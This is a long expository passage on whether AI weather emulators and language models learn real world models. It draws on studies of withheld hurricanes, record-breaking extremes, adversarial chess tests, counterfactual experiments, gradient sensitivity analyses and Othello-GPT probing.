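The retrieval view is hardest to maintain for problems no one had solved, because no training text could have contained their solutions. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid obeying these equations to infinite speed. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with heavy use of AI, that this can happen without any outside force.

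A retrieval theorist can reasonably reply that the models had read thousands of papers on fluid equations, and that a new proof can consist of known techniques in a new order. The agents could also try a great many combinations, because a proof checker can reject the bad ones automatically. Kambhampati himself has long recommended pairing language models with outside programs that verify their suggestions. The origin of the main idea is also disputed. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

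The dispute over credit affects how much of the strategy the agents devised, but a complete proof takes much more than a strategy. Trial and error has the same problem as the search for weather analogs, which is that there are too many possibilities. If a proof needs 33 steps and each step has ten plausible options, there are $10^{33}$ combinations, and 10,000 agents could test only a tiny fraction of them. A checker can discard bad suggestions, but the models have to supply good ones often enough for the search to succeed. To do that, they must be able to judge which known technique suits a situation that nobody has described.

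A retrieval theorist can still call this retrieval, but the word then covers much of what mathematicians do when they apply known methods to new problems. The theory was testable because it predicted that models would fail on unfamiliar problems, and this broader meaning of retrieval no longer implies that. The proofs are also compatible with a large collection of partial rules, so they do not show that a network holds a single model of how fluids move. They are not direct evidence about weather emulators either, which cannot benefit from trial and error in the same way because a forecast, unlike a proof, cannot be checked until the weather it predicts has happened.

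## What happens outside the training data?

A network that depends on similar past cases should fail when there are none. Researchers have tested this with the strongest tropical cyclones, record heat, strange chess positions and unpublished physics problems. These cases are unfamiliar in different ways, and a model can handle one kind and fail on another.

### What counts as outside?

A weather state can lie outside the training data in at least four ways. A value can fall outside the recorded range, as on the hottest day ever measured. Familiar values can occur in a new combination, as when strong sea winds and very humid air first arrive together. A familiar kind of event can happen in a new place, and a changed climate can shift nearly every value at once.

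Geometry makes the difference between a new value and a new combination precise. Treat each archived state $x_k$ as a point with one coordinate per variable, and consider every blend

$$\sum_k a_k x_k, \qquad a_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k a_k = 1.$$

These blends fill a region called the convex hull. If an archive contains only hot, dry days and cool, wet days, a hot, wet day lies outside the hull, even though its temperature and humidity are each within the recorded range. With many variables, almost any new state probably falls outside the hull, so the hull hardly helps to separate unusual weather from ordinary weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter criterion, which requires at least one variable to go beyond its own range in the training data.

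The range of values in the training data also varies by place. A temperature of 30°C in May might break a record in Siberia but be ordinary in Spain. GraphCast applies the same learned rule everywhere on the globe, so its training data may include values like a local record from other places.

### Withholding the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from a weather emulator's training data so that such storms would be new to it. (A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the record.) They used an early version of FourCastNet because it takes much less compute to train than GraphCast. From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, they deleted every global weather map in which the pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed almost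 all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained other networks on the full data and on data missing a random quarter of the maps but none of the strong storms.

They then had the networks forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa in ERA5. The networks that had trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The others consistently failed to forecast it. For Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours, they predicted that the storm would weaken and then slowly recover, with its pressure above 980 hPa throughout the five-day forecast. When the researchers started forecasts from storms that were already very strong, these networks predicted that the storms would weaken toward the intensities in their training data.

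The usual scores did not show the problem, because the networks trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms.

The edited archive still contained middle-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, so the networks had been trained on pressures that low, but never in a storm with the structure of a tropical cyclone. Middle-latitude storms get their energy mainly from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapor and have their strongest winds close to the center.

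Networks did much better when their training data kept strong storms in other oceans. Sun and colleagues trained more networks on archives that lacked strong storms only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. These networks predicted that all the test storms in the affected ocean would intensify, many to well below 970 hPa. For three of 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on the full archive. These results are better than one might expect, since the input implicitly includes a storm's location on the globe.

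The failure of the networks trained without any strong storms is harder to interpret because of how the researchers edited the archive. To remove every trace of the deepest pressures, they also had to delete the two maps from the 12 hours before each occurrence. The edited archive therefore contained storms near 988 hPa only if they stopped deepening. A network that learned this false pattern would predict the stalling that Sun and colleagues observed, even if it could extrapolate under fairer conditions. This doesn't support the claim that the networks had learned the physics of intensification, because that physics would provide a basis for predicting stronger storms. But the test measures resistance to misleading data as well as the ability to extrapolate.

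The researchers also checked a physical relation that holds closely in real cyclones above the lowest layer of air. The inward force from the pressure difference balances the centrifugal and Coriolis effects:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV,$$

where $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the storm's center, $V$ the wind around it, $g$ gravity and $f$ the strength of the Coriolis effect. Within about 200 km of the center, forecasts from the networks with full training broke this balance about as badly as forecasts from the networks without strong storms. Examples of strong storms had taught the networks how such storms usually develop, without teaching them this relation between wind and pressure.

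### Rain in Dubai

The idea for the withheld-storm experiments came from a real storm that some of the same researchers had been analyzing. In April 2024 it flooded Dubai with 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 km across. The previous maximum there in ERA5 was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm and FuXi about 25 mm.

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares two explanations for GraphCast's success. The model may have learned from weaker storms in the same place ("extrapolation") or from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere ("translocation"). The northward wind and the humidity over Dubai each had precedents, but together they carried more moisture north than at any earlier time in the archive for that area. Many similar storms elsewhere between 20° and 50°N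 had carried as much moisture and produced as much rain. Sun and colleagues conclude that GraphCast learned from those storms.

Their evidence is indirect, because retraining GraphCast without the other storms would have taken too much computing. They instead calculated how the six-hour rain forecast for Dubai would respond to a small change in the input at each point on the globe. The forecast responded to changes at points from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific, which they take as support for translocation. But translocation is a claim about which past storms shaped the network's parameters, and this calculation only measures which parts of the input affect the forecast. A network that used only nearby weather could still learn from storms everywhere if it applied the same rule at every location. The withheld-storm experiments are better support, though they used a different emulator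 and a different kind of storm.

The researchers also looked for extrapolation and found no sign of it, but blur limits what they could detect. They selected five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type from 2020 to 2023, each peaking at 90 mm or more in 12 hours. The training data included a peak of 126 mm, so none of these amounts was new, yet GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose to 44 mm, well above the local record, when it started one day ahead, so novelty alone can't explain the low five-day figure. In *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* (October 2026), the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth presented learning from other regions as a way for emulators to forecast unprecedented events. The Dubai case supports this for events that are unprecedented only locally.

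### Record heat, cold and wind

Individual storms make small samples, so Zhang and colleagues collected every local temperature and wind record in a year. For each land grid point outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The samples are effectively smaller than these counts, because one heat wave can break records at thousands of neighboring points.

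The study compared HRES, ECMWF's physics-based model, with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and separately with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted for operational use. Across all weather in 2020, the emulators mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest at short lead times. The emulators made record heat too cool, record cold too warm and record winds too weak, and predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if each forecast had a soft limit near the old record. HRES's errors grew much less.

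Zhang and colleagues take this as strong evidence of a "structural extrapolation problem". However, an emulator that predicts the average of the possible outcomes would show a similar pattern with no limit at all. Suppose that temperatures vary around normal in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4°C. An ideal average forecast has a correlation of 0.96 with the outcome, and a physics-based forecast with realistic variability has a correlation of 0.95. On days that turn out $y$ degrees above normal, the two forecasts average

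$$0.96^2\,y \approx 0.92\,y \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95\,y.$$

On a day 12°C above normal, the emulator therefore falls short by 0.9°C on average and the physics-based model by 0.6°C. The emulator has a smaller root-mean-square error than the physics-based model over all days (1.12°C against 1.26°C), but a larger one on days 12°C above normal (1.43°C against 1.39°C). The emulator's average shortfall also grows in proportion to $y$.

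The underlying problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma, is that a score that counts only the days when a record fell never penalizes a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues were aware of this and also compared cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had predicted a record. HRES still had the smaller errors. The gap in the worked example would also tend to widen as forecasts get longer and both correlations fall, but the gap they found was widest in short forecasts. Averaging is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

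In a follow-up on the scoring itself, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora on records from 2022. HRES tended to do better when they scored only the records that occurred, and the emulators generally did better under scores that also counted false alarms. The emulators mainly failed to predict records that occurred, while HRES more often predicted records that did not happen. No score can establish which fault is worse, and one of those that favored the emulators penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues trace most of the difference to forecasts that are systematically too high or too low. The emulators were not much worse than HRES at identifying when a record was likely.

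These emulators also belong to an "older generation", as the researcher Leonardo Olivetti told Tandon (2026) in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Newer ones produce ensembles, which removes the incentive to average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. At three days ahead, the emulators' probability forecasts for records scored 24% and 21% better than ECMWF's. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. Part of the gap arose because the members of ECMWF's ensemble were too similar to one another. A standard statistical adjustment cut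 the share of records above its whole range to 9% to 16%, though the emulators still had better probability scores.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that emulators can't forecast values beyond the local record. It doesn't show that they can exceed everything in their training data, because a local monthly record may be an ordinary temperature somewhere else. It also doesn't contradict the withheld-storm experiments. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports that two operational emulators outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by more near tropical cyclones than over the globe as a whole, but nobody had removed strong cyclones from the emulators' training data.

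### A warmer climate

Climate change alters many values at once. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow and colleagues started AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from simulated weather in a climate 2.9°C warmer. The forecasts were still skillful, and Sun and colleagues cite them as a sign that emulators learn some dynamics. But two of the three emulators drifted toward the cooler climate of their training data, much as the networks trained without strong storms weakened the storms they were given.

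An emulator could make good short forecasts in a warmer climate by using what it learned from other regions. Much of a warmer world's weather resembles weather that already occurs closer to the equator or later in spring, so the training data may include most of the patterns the emulator needs. The drift is harder to explain if the emulator has fully learned the underlying law, although these emulators also lack information about the ocean, which helps keep a warmer atmosphere warm.

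### Forcing illegal chess moves

Chess allows a harder test, because a computer can generate new positions and check exactly which moves are legal. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small transformers on lists of chess moves. They call a network "sound" if its top-ranked move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. The best networks made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary games.

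The researchers then wrote an opponent that plays White and tries to provoke an illegal reply. Let $s$ be the game so far, $W(s)$ the set of legal next moves, and $M(b \mid s)$ the probability that the network gives to move $b$. The opponent chooses

$$a^* = \underset{a \in W(s)}{\arg\max}\; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa).$$

For each of its legal moves $a$, the opponent finds the illegal reply to which the network assigns the highest probability. It then plays the legal move for which that probability is highest.

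None of the networks was sound. The opponent forced a network trained on 10 million random games into an illegal move in 97% of games. A network trained on 16 million human games failed in just under 40% of games that began with an opening from its training data, 67% of those that began with 20 random legal moves, and 86% of those that began with 60. Against an opponent that played at random, its failure rate rose from 11% to 50% as the openings became more random. The pieces and rules were familiar in all these games, so the network was failing on new combinations.

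Some networks became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity infer that these networks lack a picture of the board that is independent of the game's length. A simpler possible explanation is that networks of this design learn a separate code for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusted the codes for places beyond the end of the longest game.

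Soundness is a demanding standard, because a single illegal move in any possible game disproves it. The opponent also reads the network's probabilities, an advantage with no equivalent in ordinary play or in weather forecasting. The results show that a network can make a very high share of legal moves and still have large gaps in its knowledge of chess. They are weak evidence of how a large, general language model would do, because these networks had 86 million parameters and trained only on chess.

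### Unpublished physics calculations

Leading language models do very well on some problems that are new to them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run its own programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. It got 46 without web access, and since many of the problems depend on formulas from research papers, Chandra and colleagues infer that the model has memorized much of the literature.

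Some contributors supplied results from their private notes. More often, they changed a calculation from a recent paper so that the old answer no longer helped. One problem concerns a type of black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, while the closest published paper treats five dimensions. A solver has to find or remember the method, adapt the equations, solve them numerically and take care at points where the equations break down. Chandra and colleagues call such problems "turn-the-crank" research because they apply known techniques to a new case.

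In this respect, the problems resemble forecasting a strong cyclone in an ocean where the network's training data contained none. Both require a new answer that can be reached with a method learned from other cases. A system that could only return stored answers would fail, so the result is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can adapt methods to cases outside its training data. It is weaker evidence that the model can invent a method, because these problems do not require it to.

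Unlike an emulator, the agent can also write a program to do the simulation. Another of the problems concerns disturbances in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, and the expected solution is to write a program that solves the Navier–Stokes equations. A correct program applies to flows unlike any in the training text. The model has to select the right equations and a method for solving them, but its own network does not have to compute how the fluid changes over time.

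### How researchers establish that a case is new

Weather researchers can search the archive and state exactly how new an event is, as Sun and colleagues did for Dubai. They can also delete the relevant cases, retrain the network and compare it with one that lost an equal amount of other data. This comparison lets them attribute a failure to the missing storms, but it takes a lot of computing even for a small emulator. Sun and colleagues trained 25 networks, each for about a week on four graphics processors. Balogh and Jelasity had similar control over their chess data.

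For leading language models this is rarely possible. Their developers mostly keep the training text secret, and retraining one without a chosen topic would cost too much. Chandra and colleagues therefore have to use each problem's history to argue that it is new. To their knowledge, nobody had published the answer, and a solver could not easily guess it. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the researchers can't rule out that an answer had leaked. Even if none did, nobody outside the developer can measure how similar each problem was to the closest worked example in the training text.

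But physicists can write new problems whenever they need them, while meteorologists have to wait for record weather or simulate it. Secret training text is also mainly a problem for interpreting successes, because a hidden copy of the answer could explain why a model solved a problem but not why it failed.

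## Do the models respond correctly when conditions are changed?

The winds, pressures and humidity in any archived storm, even the strongest, developed together. An experimenter can instead change one of them and leave the rest alone. This tests a model more than an ordinary forecast does, because a model that relies on correlations can forecast well and still give the wrong answer when someone sets one of the correlated quantities by hand.

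### Observing a condition and setting it

Suppose that a barometer reads low on half of all days, and that rain follows 70% of the low readings and 20% of the others. Someone who sees a low reading should raise their estimate of the chance of rain from 45% to 70%. Someone who pushes the needle down with a finger should leave it at 45%, because the needle responds to the weather and has no effect on it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

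$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{low}) = 0.70, \qquad P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{low})) = 0.45.$$

Weather emulators face a subtler version of this problem, because their inputs overlap. When the lower half of the atmosphere warms by 1°C, it expands and lifts the 500 hPa pressure surface, about five kilometers up, by roughly 20 m. Suppose that in some archive the height anomaly $h$, in meters, is always exactly 20 times the temperature anomaly $T$, and that tomorrow's temperature anomaly $y$ always equals today's. Every rule of the form

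$$y = aT + (1-a)\,\frac{h}{20}$$

then fits the archive perfectly, whatever the value of $a$. A network with $a = 0$ ignores temperature altogether. If an experimenter warms the air in its input by 1°C and leaves the height alone, it predicts no warming. A physics-based model would predict 1°C, because it calculates the height from the temperature. Forecast scores cannot distinguish one value of $a$ from another, but this experiment can.

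### Four experiments on Pangu-Weather

Hakim and Masanam started their experiments from the average conditions of a season. An average weather map is smoother than any real one, so it was unlike every state in Pangu-Weather's training data. To hold the average state steady, they subtracted the change that the network would make to it at each step. If $G$ is one step of the network, $\bar x$ the average state and $f$ anything added at every step, they computed

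$$x_{t+1} = G(x_t) - \big[G(\bar x) - \bar x\big] + f.$$

With no disturbance, the state stays at $\bar x$ forever. Anything that develops must therefore come from the disturbance.

In the heating experiment, $f$ warmed the air over a broad stretch of the tropics, centered near Indonesia, by 0.1°C per day. According to a theory by Taroh Matsuno and Adrian Gill, low-level wind should blow along the equator toward the heat, and air should circulate around two lows, one on each side of the equator. Waves should also leave the tropics and form a chain of highs and lows at higher latitudes. Pangu-Weather produced all these features, and the chain was stronger in the winter hemisphere, as expected. After 20 days, the 500 hPa surface had shifted by more than 100 m in places, which is a large response to only 2°C of total heating. It is hard to tell whether the size is right without a matching run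 of a physics-based model.

For the cyclone experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed a trough of low pressure at the 500 hPa level over the northwestern Pacific in winter. Theory predicts that such a trough will draw energy from the temperature contrast across the jet stream and set off a surface storm to its east. It should also spread into a group of waves that travels faster than any single trough. All of this happened within four days. In summer conditions the storms were much weaker, which is also realistic. But this test is easier than it looks, because the researchers built the trough from statistical relationships in ERA5, which gave its winds, temperatures and pressures their usual proportions. The training data must have contained many similar troughs and the storms that followed them.

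The third experiment lowered the 500 hPa surface by up to 100 m in the same region but left the wind and temperature at their average values. Air should then accelerate toward the low, and the Coriolis effect should turn the wind clockwise until it blows around the low instead of into it.

| | 1 hour | 3 hours | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added wind | about 5 m/s, toward the low | about 10 m/s, turning clockwise | nearly parallel to the height contours |
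| Height at the center of the low | −89 m | −74 m | −58 m |

The timing is roughly right for that latitude. When the researchers moved the disturbance to the equator, where the Coriolis effect vanishes, the wind turned more slowly. This is the most convincing of the four results, because large-scale weather seldom departs this far from balance and the network had few examples to copy. Hakim and Masanam used three separately trained versions of Pangu-Weather, with steps of one, three and six hours, and all three gave a consistent sequence. However, theory does not give an exact result to compare with, and a physics-based model started from the same state would produce rapid oscillations that Pangu-Weather's response lacks.

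The last experiment concerned hurricanes, which can grow from lows that are strong enough if the air is moist. The researchers placed lows of different strengths over the tropical Atlantic in average late-summer conditions. Those weaker than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while stronger ones grew rapidly and took more northerly tracks, as real storms do. When the researchers set the humidity to zero, a low that had grown rapidly in moist air decayed instead. A network that had only learned to associate dry air with weak storms would also predict decay, so this result is weaker evidence than a correct rate of decay would be.

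The researchers judged all four results by eye. This was enough to provide good evidence against the instant global response they had expected, but it did not measure how accurate the responses were.

### Similar tests on other models

*Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (2024) supports the cyclone result with a different emulator, SFNO. The test, which is standard for physics-based models, adds a small disturbance to an idealized, moist jet stream. SFNO stayed stable, and its state after five days was broadly what meteorologists expect.

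*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) later made a quantitative comparison with physics-based models, but it tested NeuralGCM, a hybrid in which a conventional program solves the equations of motion and a neural network handles processes such as cloud formation. The study raised sea surface temperatures everywhere by 2°C and 4°C in 36-year simulations. Global average temperature and rainfall responded much as they do in physics-based climate models, but the warming of the upper atmosphere and the winds of the stratosphere did not. NeuralGCM also reproduced the pressure waves, a chain of highs and lows, that El Niño sets off, though it exaggerated the response. These results are weak evidence on whether a network can learn such responses from data, because NeuralGCM's conventional program calculates how the waves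 travel.

### Sensitivity to every small change

Hakim and Masanam tried a handful of changes. A gradient-based sensitivity test covers all small changes at once, by asking which of them would most alter a forecast. Let $J$ be some number calculated from the forecast, such as the energy of the wind over a particular bay, and let $x_i$ be the individual values in the starting state. For small changes $\delta x_i$,

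$$\delta J \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}\,\delta x_i.$$

Each derivative gives the effect of changing one value slightly while the others stay the same. In the temperature and height example, the derivative with respect to $T$ is $a$, which could not be determined from forecast scores. A computer can find all of a network's derivatives in one backward pass, using the same method that adjusts the parameters in training. For a physics-based model, researchers usually have to write a separate program, called an adjoint, to compute the derivatives, which can then serve as a reference.

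In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. They asked which changes to the starting state would most have changed SFNO's 36-hour forecast of wind energy over the Bay of Biscay. The network's gradients and those of the adjoint were both strongest in a narrow filament of moist air west of Portugal, and the patterns for temperature and wind were also very similar. When they changed the starting state along the gradients, by amounts comparable to ordinary measurement error, the storm strengthened. The opposite change weakened it by about as much.

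The storm was in SFNO's training data, but this matters less than it would for a forecast score, because the data did not identify which patch of moisture made the storm grow. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the network had learned some real dependencies. As in the earlier experiments, though, the comparison was made by eye, and the two models differed in their variables, resolution and starting data.

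Baño-Medina and colleagues also found two faults. The gradients showed an influence from the upper atmosphere that has no known physical basis, and they were much stronger for the heights of pressure surfaces than for other variables. The same dependence on height appeared in two typhoons. SFNO seems to rely on these heights as a convenient summary, much like the network with a low value of $a$. This does little harm in ordinary forecasts, where height and temperature are consistent, but SFNO could respond incorrectly when an experimenter changes temperature or moisture alone.

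GraphCast did worse in a similar comparison. In *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) changed the wind at a single point in the jet stream and calculated the effect six hours later. Part of the disturbance moved downstream, as it should, but a strong remnant stayed where it had started. They also worked backward from the temperature at one location six hours ahead. GraphCast's forecast depended on the earlier temperature only at that location, whereas the physics-based model's depended on temperatures upstream, where the air and waves had come from. GraphCast was also about ten times as sensitive to moisture as the physics-based model.

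Some of these differences may be less serious than they look. The reference adjoint left out clouds and convection, through which moisture has much of its effect, so its sensitivity to moisture may be too low. The stationary remnant may come from GraphCast's design, which adds a predicted change to the latest state. If the network doesn't respond to a spike at one grid point, the spike stays in the forecast unchanged. That would be a fault in its response to tiny features, which need not affect larger ones and would not explain the missing upstream temperatures. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes a more favorable result for GraphDOP, the ECMWF network trained directly on observations, whose sensitivities formed physically coherent patterns.

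In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) avoided mismatched references by using a simpler system, a layer of fluid that circulates because of a temperature difference. They trained four kinds of network on simulations of the fluid and compared the networks' gradients with those from an adjoint of the same simulation. All four networks forecast well, with average relative errors below about 0.12 even after 100 steps, but their gradients differed far more. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match in pattern, the most accurate forecaster scored about 0.8, while the second most accurate scored only about 0.3, no better than the least accurate. Larger changes to the starting state produced the same ranking, so the faulty gradients reflected how the networks really responded. A network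 can therefore forecast well even if its forecasts depend on the starting state in the wrong way, although the best forecaster in this experiment also had the best gradients.

### The 2021 heatwave

A gradient describes how the network responds to a change, and the atmosphere may respond differently. The two can be hard to separate, as research on the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest shows. In *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, Vonich and Hakim (2024) used GraphCast's gradients to look for a starting state that would have led to a good forecast ten days ahead. They ran the forecast, measured its error, adjusted every value in the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this. Training works similarly, but it adjusts the network's parameters instead of the starting state. The error fell by about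 90%. Pangu-Weather's forecast also improved when it started from the altered state, so they argued that the changes had mostly corrected errors in the estimate of the starting weather rather than just offsetting faults in GraphCast.

Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*. They started eight AI models, including GraphCast, from this state and from another that had led to a good physics-based forecast, and the accuracy of the results varied widely. Using 1,000-member ensembles of NeuralGCM, they also found that more than one starting state led to an accurate long forecast. They suggested that such states may work because their errors cancel the model's errors.

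Vonich and Hakim's later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), supports the same conclusion. They report that altering the starting state cut GraphCast's ten-day error by an average of 86% across 732 starting times, while the same altered states improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts by 21% at most. In a new experiment, they kept the original starting state and trained a small correction to GraphCast for each forecast. With about 90,000 parameters, this correction also cut the ten-day error by 86%. An improved forecast therefore does not show whether the original error came from the starting state or the model.

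They then used GraphCast to change the starting state only when the change also helped Pangu-Weather. With this restriction, GraphCast's error fell by 31% instead of 79%, while Pangu-Weather's fell by 21% instead of 14%. Much of the original change, which was computed from GraphCast's gradients, evidently helped only GraphCast. The 90% improvement is therefore not evidence that GraphCast's response matched the atmosphere's. Researchers who adjust the starting states of physics-based models have struggled with the same ambiguity for decades.

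### Changing the rules for a language model

An experimenter can tell a language model about a changed condition in the prompt. *Reasoning or Reciting?*, a 2023 paper by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, tested models on familiar tasks and on versions with one rule changed. For example, 45 + 26 is 71 in ordinary arithmetic but 72 in base nine, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base ten but made many more mistakes in base nine. In a chess task, knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and the models had to decide whether an opening was legal.

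The researchers asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new rule, so misunderstanding could not explain all of the errors. The models still solved many altered problems, which a system that only recited answers could not have done. These tasks changed the logic of the problems, whereas Kambhampati's renamed block puzzles changed only the wording. The tasks are now mainly of historical interest, because all the models tested have long been superseded and a current one can write a program to add in any base.

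In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) test whether language models can predict how much difference a change will make, which is a harder skill. They use Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations trade, expand and fight. They continue a saved game once without changes, once after an edit such as giving a civilization more money or changing its attitude to a neighbor, and once after a "placebo" edit that should have little or no effect. A language model reads a report of the game so far and predicts quantities such as a civilization's later wealth, with and without each edit.

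If $d$ is the real effect of an edit and $\hat d$ the predicted effect, the score for the size of the effects is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum |\hat d - d|}{\sum |d|}.$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and a model that always predicts no effect scores 0. Suppose an edit raises a city's output by 10 units and the model predicts a rise of 25. The model gets the direction right but scores $1 - 15/10 = -0.5$.

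Most of the 11 language models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but in the standard version of the game, all 11 scored below zero on predicting their size. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60. Chance events in the game limit the best achievable score to about 0.39, but they don't explain the negative scores, because a model could avoid those by predicting no effect. The models overreacted, and they changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real edits. Skill at ordinary forecasts did not reliably indicate skill at predicting the effects of edits. GLM-5.3 was the best of the 11 at predicting quantities in unedited games, but well behind Claude Opus 5 at predicting the direction of an edit's effect.

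Li and colleagues call the models "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators". The results from their reference system suggest a milder conclusion. That system, GPT-5.6 Sol with tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, scored 0.13 for size and was much better at ignoring placebos. Much of the plain model's failure therefore occurred because it lacked information about how this game works or had no means of calculating the consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted effects better when it wrote and ran a small simulator.

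In a kind of placebo test on SFNO, Baño-Medina and colleagues moved their alterations for Xynthia to regions that should not have affected the storm, and the forecast hardly changed. This is limited evidence that SFNO responds correctly, because they chose regions where the network's own gradients were weak.

### What counts as the right answer?

Passing these tests is informative for weather because the right answer comes from outside the network and its training data. A pass is more informative when the theory specifies more. A network could predict by chance that dry air weakens a hurricane, but it is much less likely to get the wind direction right by chance after one, three and six hours. The existing evidence suggests that emulators respond to many changes in roughly the right way, but does not show that their responses are accurate in detail. The gradient studies have found some responses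 that are wrong.

For most of what text describes, nobody knows what would happen under different conditions. Historians can argue about what would have happened if a parliament had rejected a law, but they can't rerun the year to find out. Games, computer code and formal systems are exceptions, because an experimenter can change a rule or a line of code and see what follows. A language model's score on such tasks measures how well it predicts the effects of changes in those systems, and extending the result to politics or medicine requires further argument.

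A correct answer about a familiar change is also weaker evidence of a world model in a language model than in an emulator. ERA5 contains only weather that occurred. The text used to train language models includes reports of experiments, textbook explanations of cause and effect, and arguments about what might have been, so a model can sometimes recall what a change does without working it out. Testing with altered rules or newly generated game worlds reduces this problem, because the answers are unlikely to be in the training text.

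## What can be found and altered inside the networks?

Changing a model's input can show whether its responses are right, but not how the network produces them. Researchers can also examine the numbers that a network computes between its input and output, using probes and sparse autoencoders to help find quantities represented in them. They can then edit the numbers to test whether the network uses those quantities.

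### Reading the board in Othello-GPT

The classic example is Othello-GPT, the small network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves. After each move, each of its eight layers holds a list of 512 numbers, $x$. A probe takes this list and scores three answers for a given square: black, white or empty. A linear probe computes the scores as weighted sums, $Wx$. A non-linear probe has an extra step,

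$$W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The linear probe misread at least 20% of the squares in every layer, while the non-linear probe misread only 1.7% in the best layer. Because a non-linear probe can work out some of the board's state itself, the researchers also tested one on an untrained copy of the network with random parameters. It misread about 26% of the squares, so the trained network, not the probe, had done most of the reconstruction.

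To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted $x$ in small steps until the probe read a black disc:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}.$$

Here $L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers, because the network otherwise partly restored the original disc from its record of earlier moves. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the edit.

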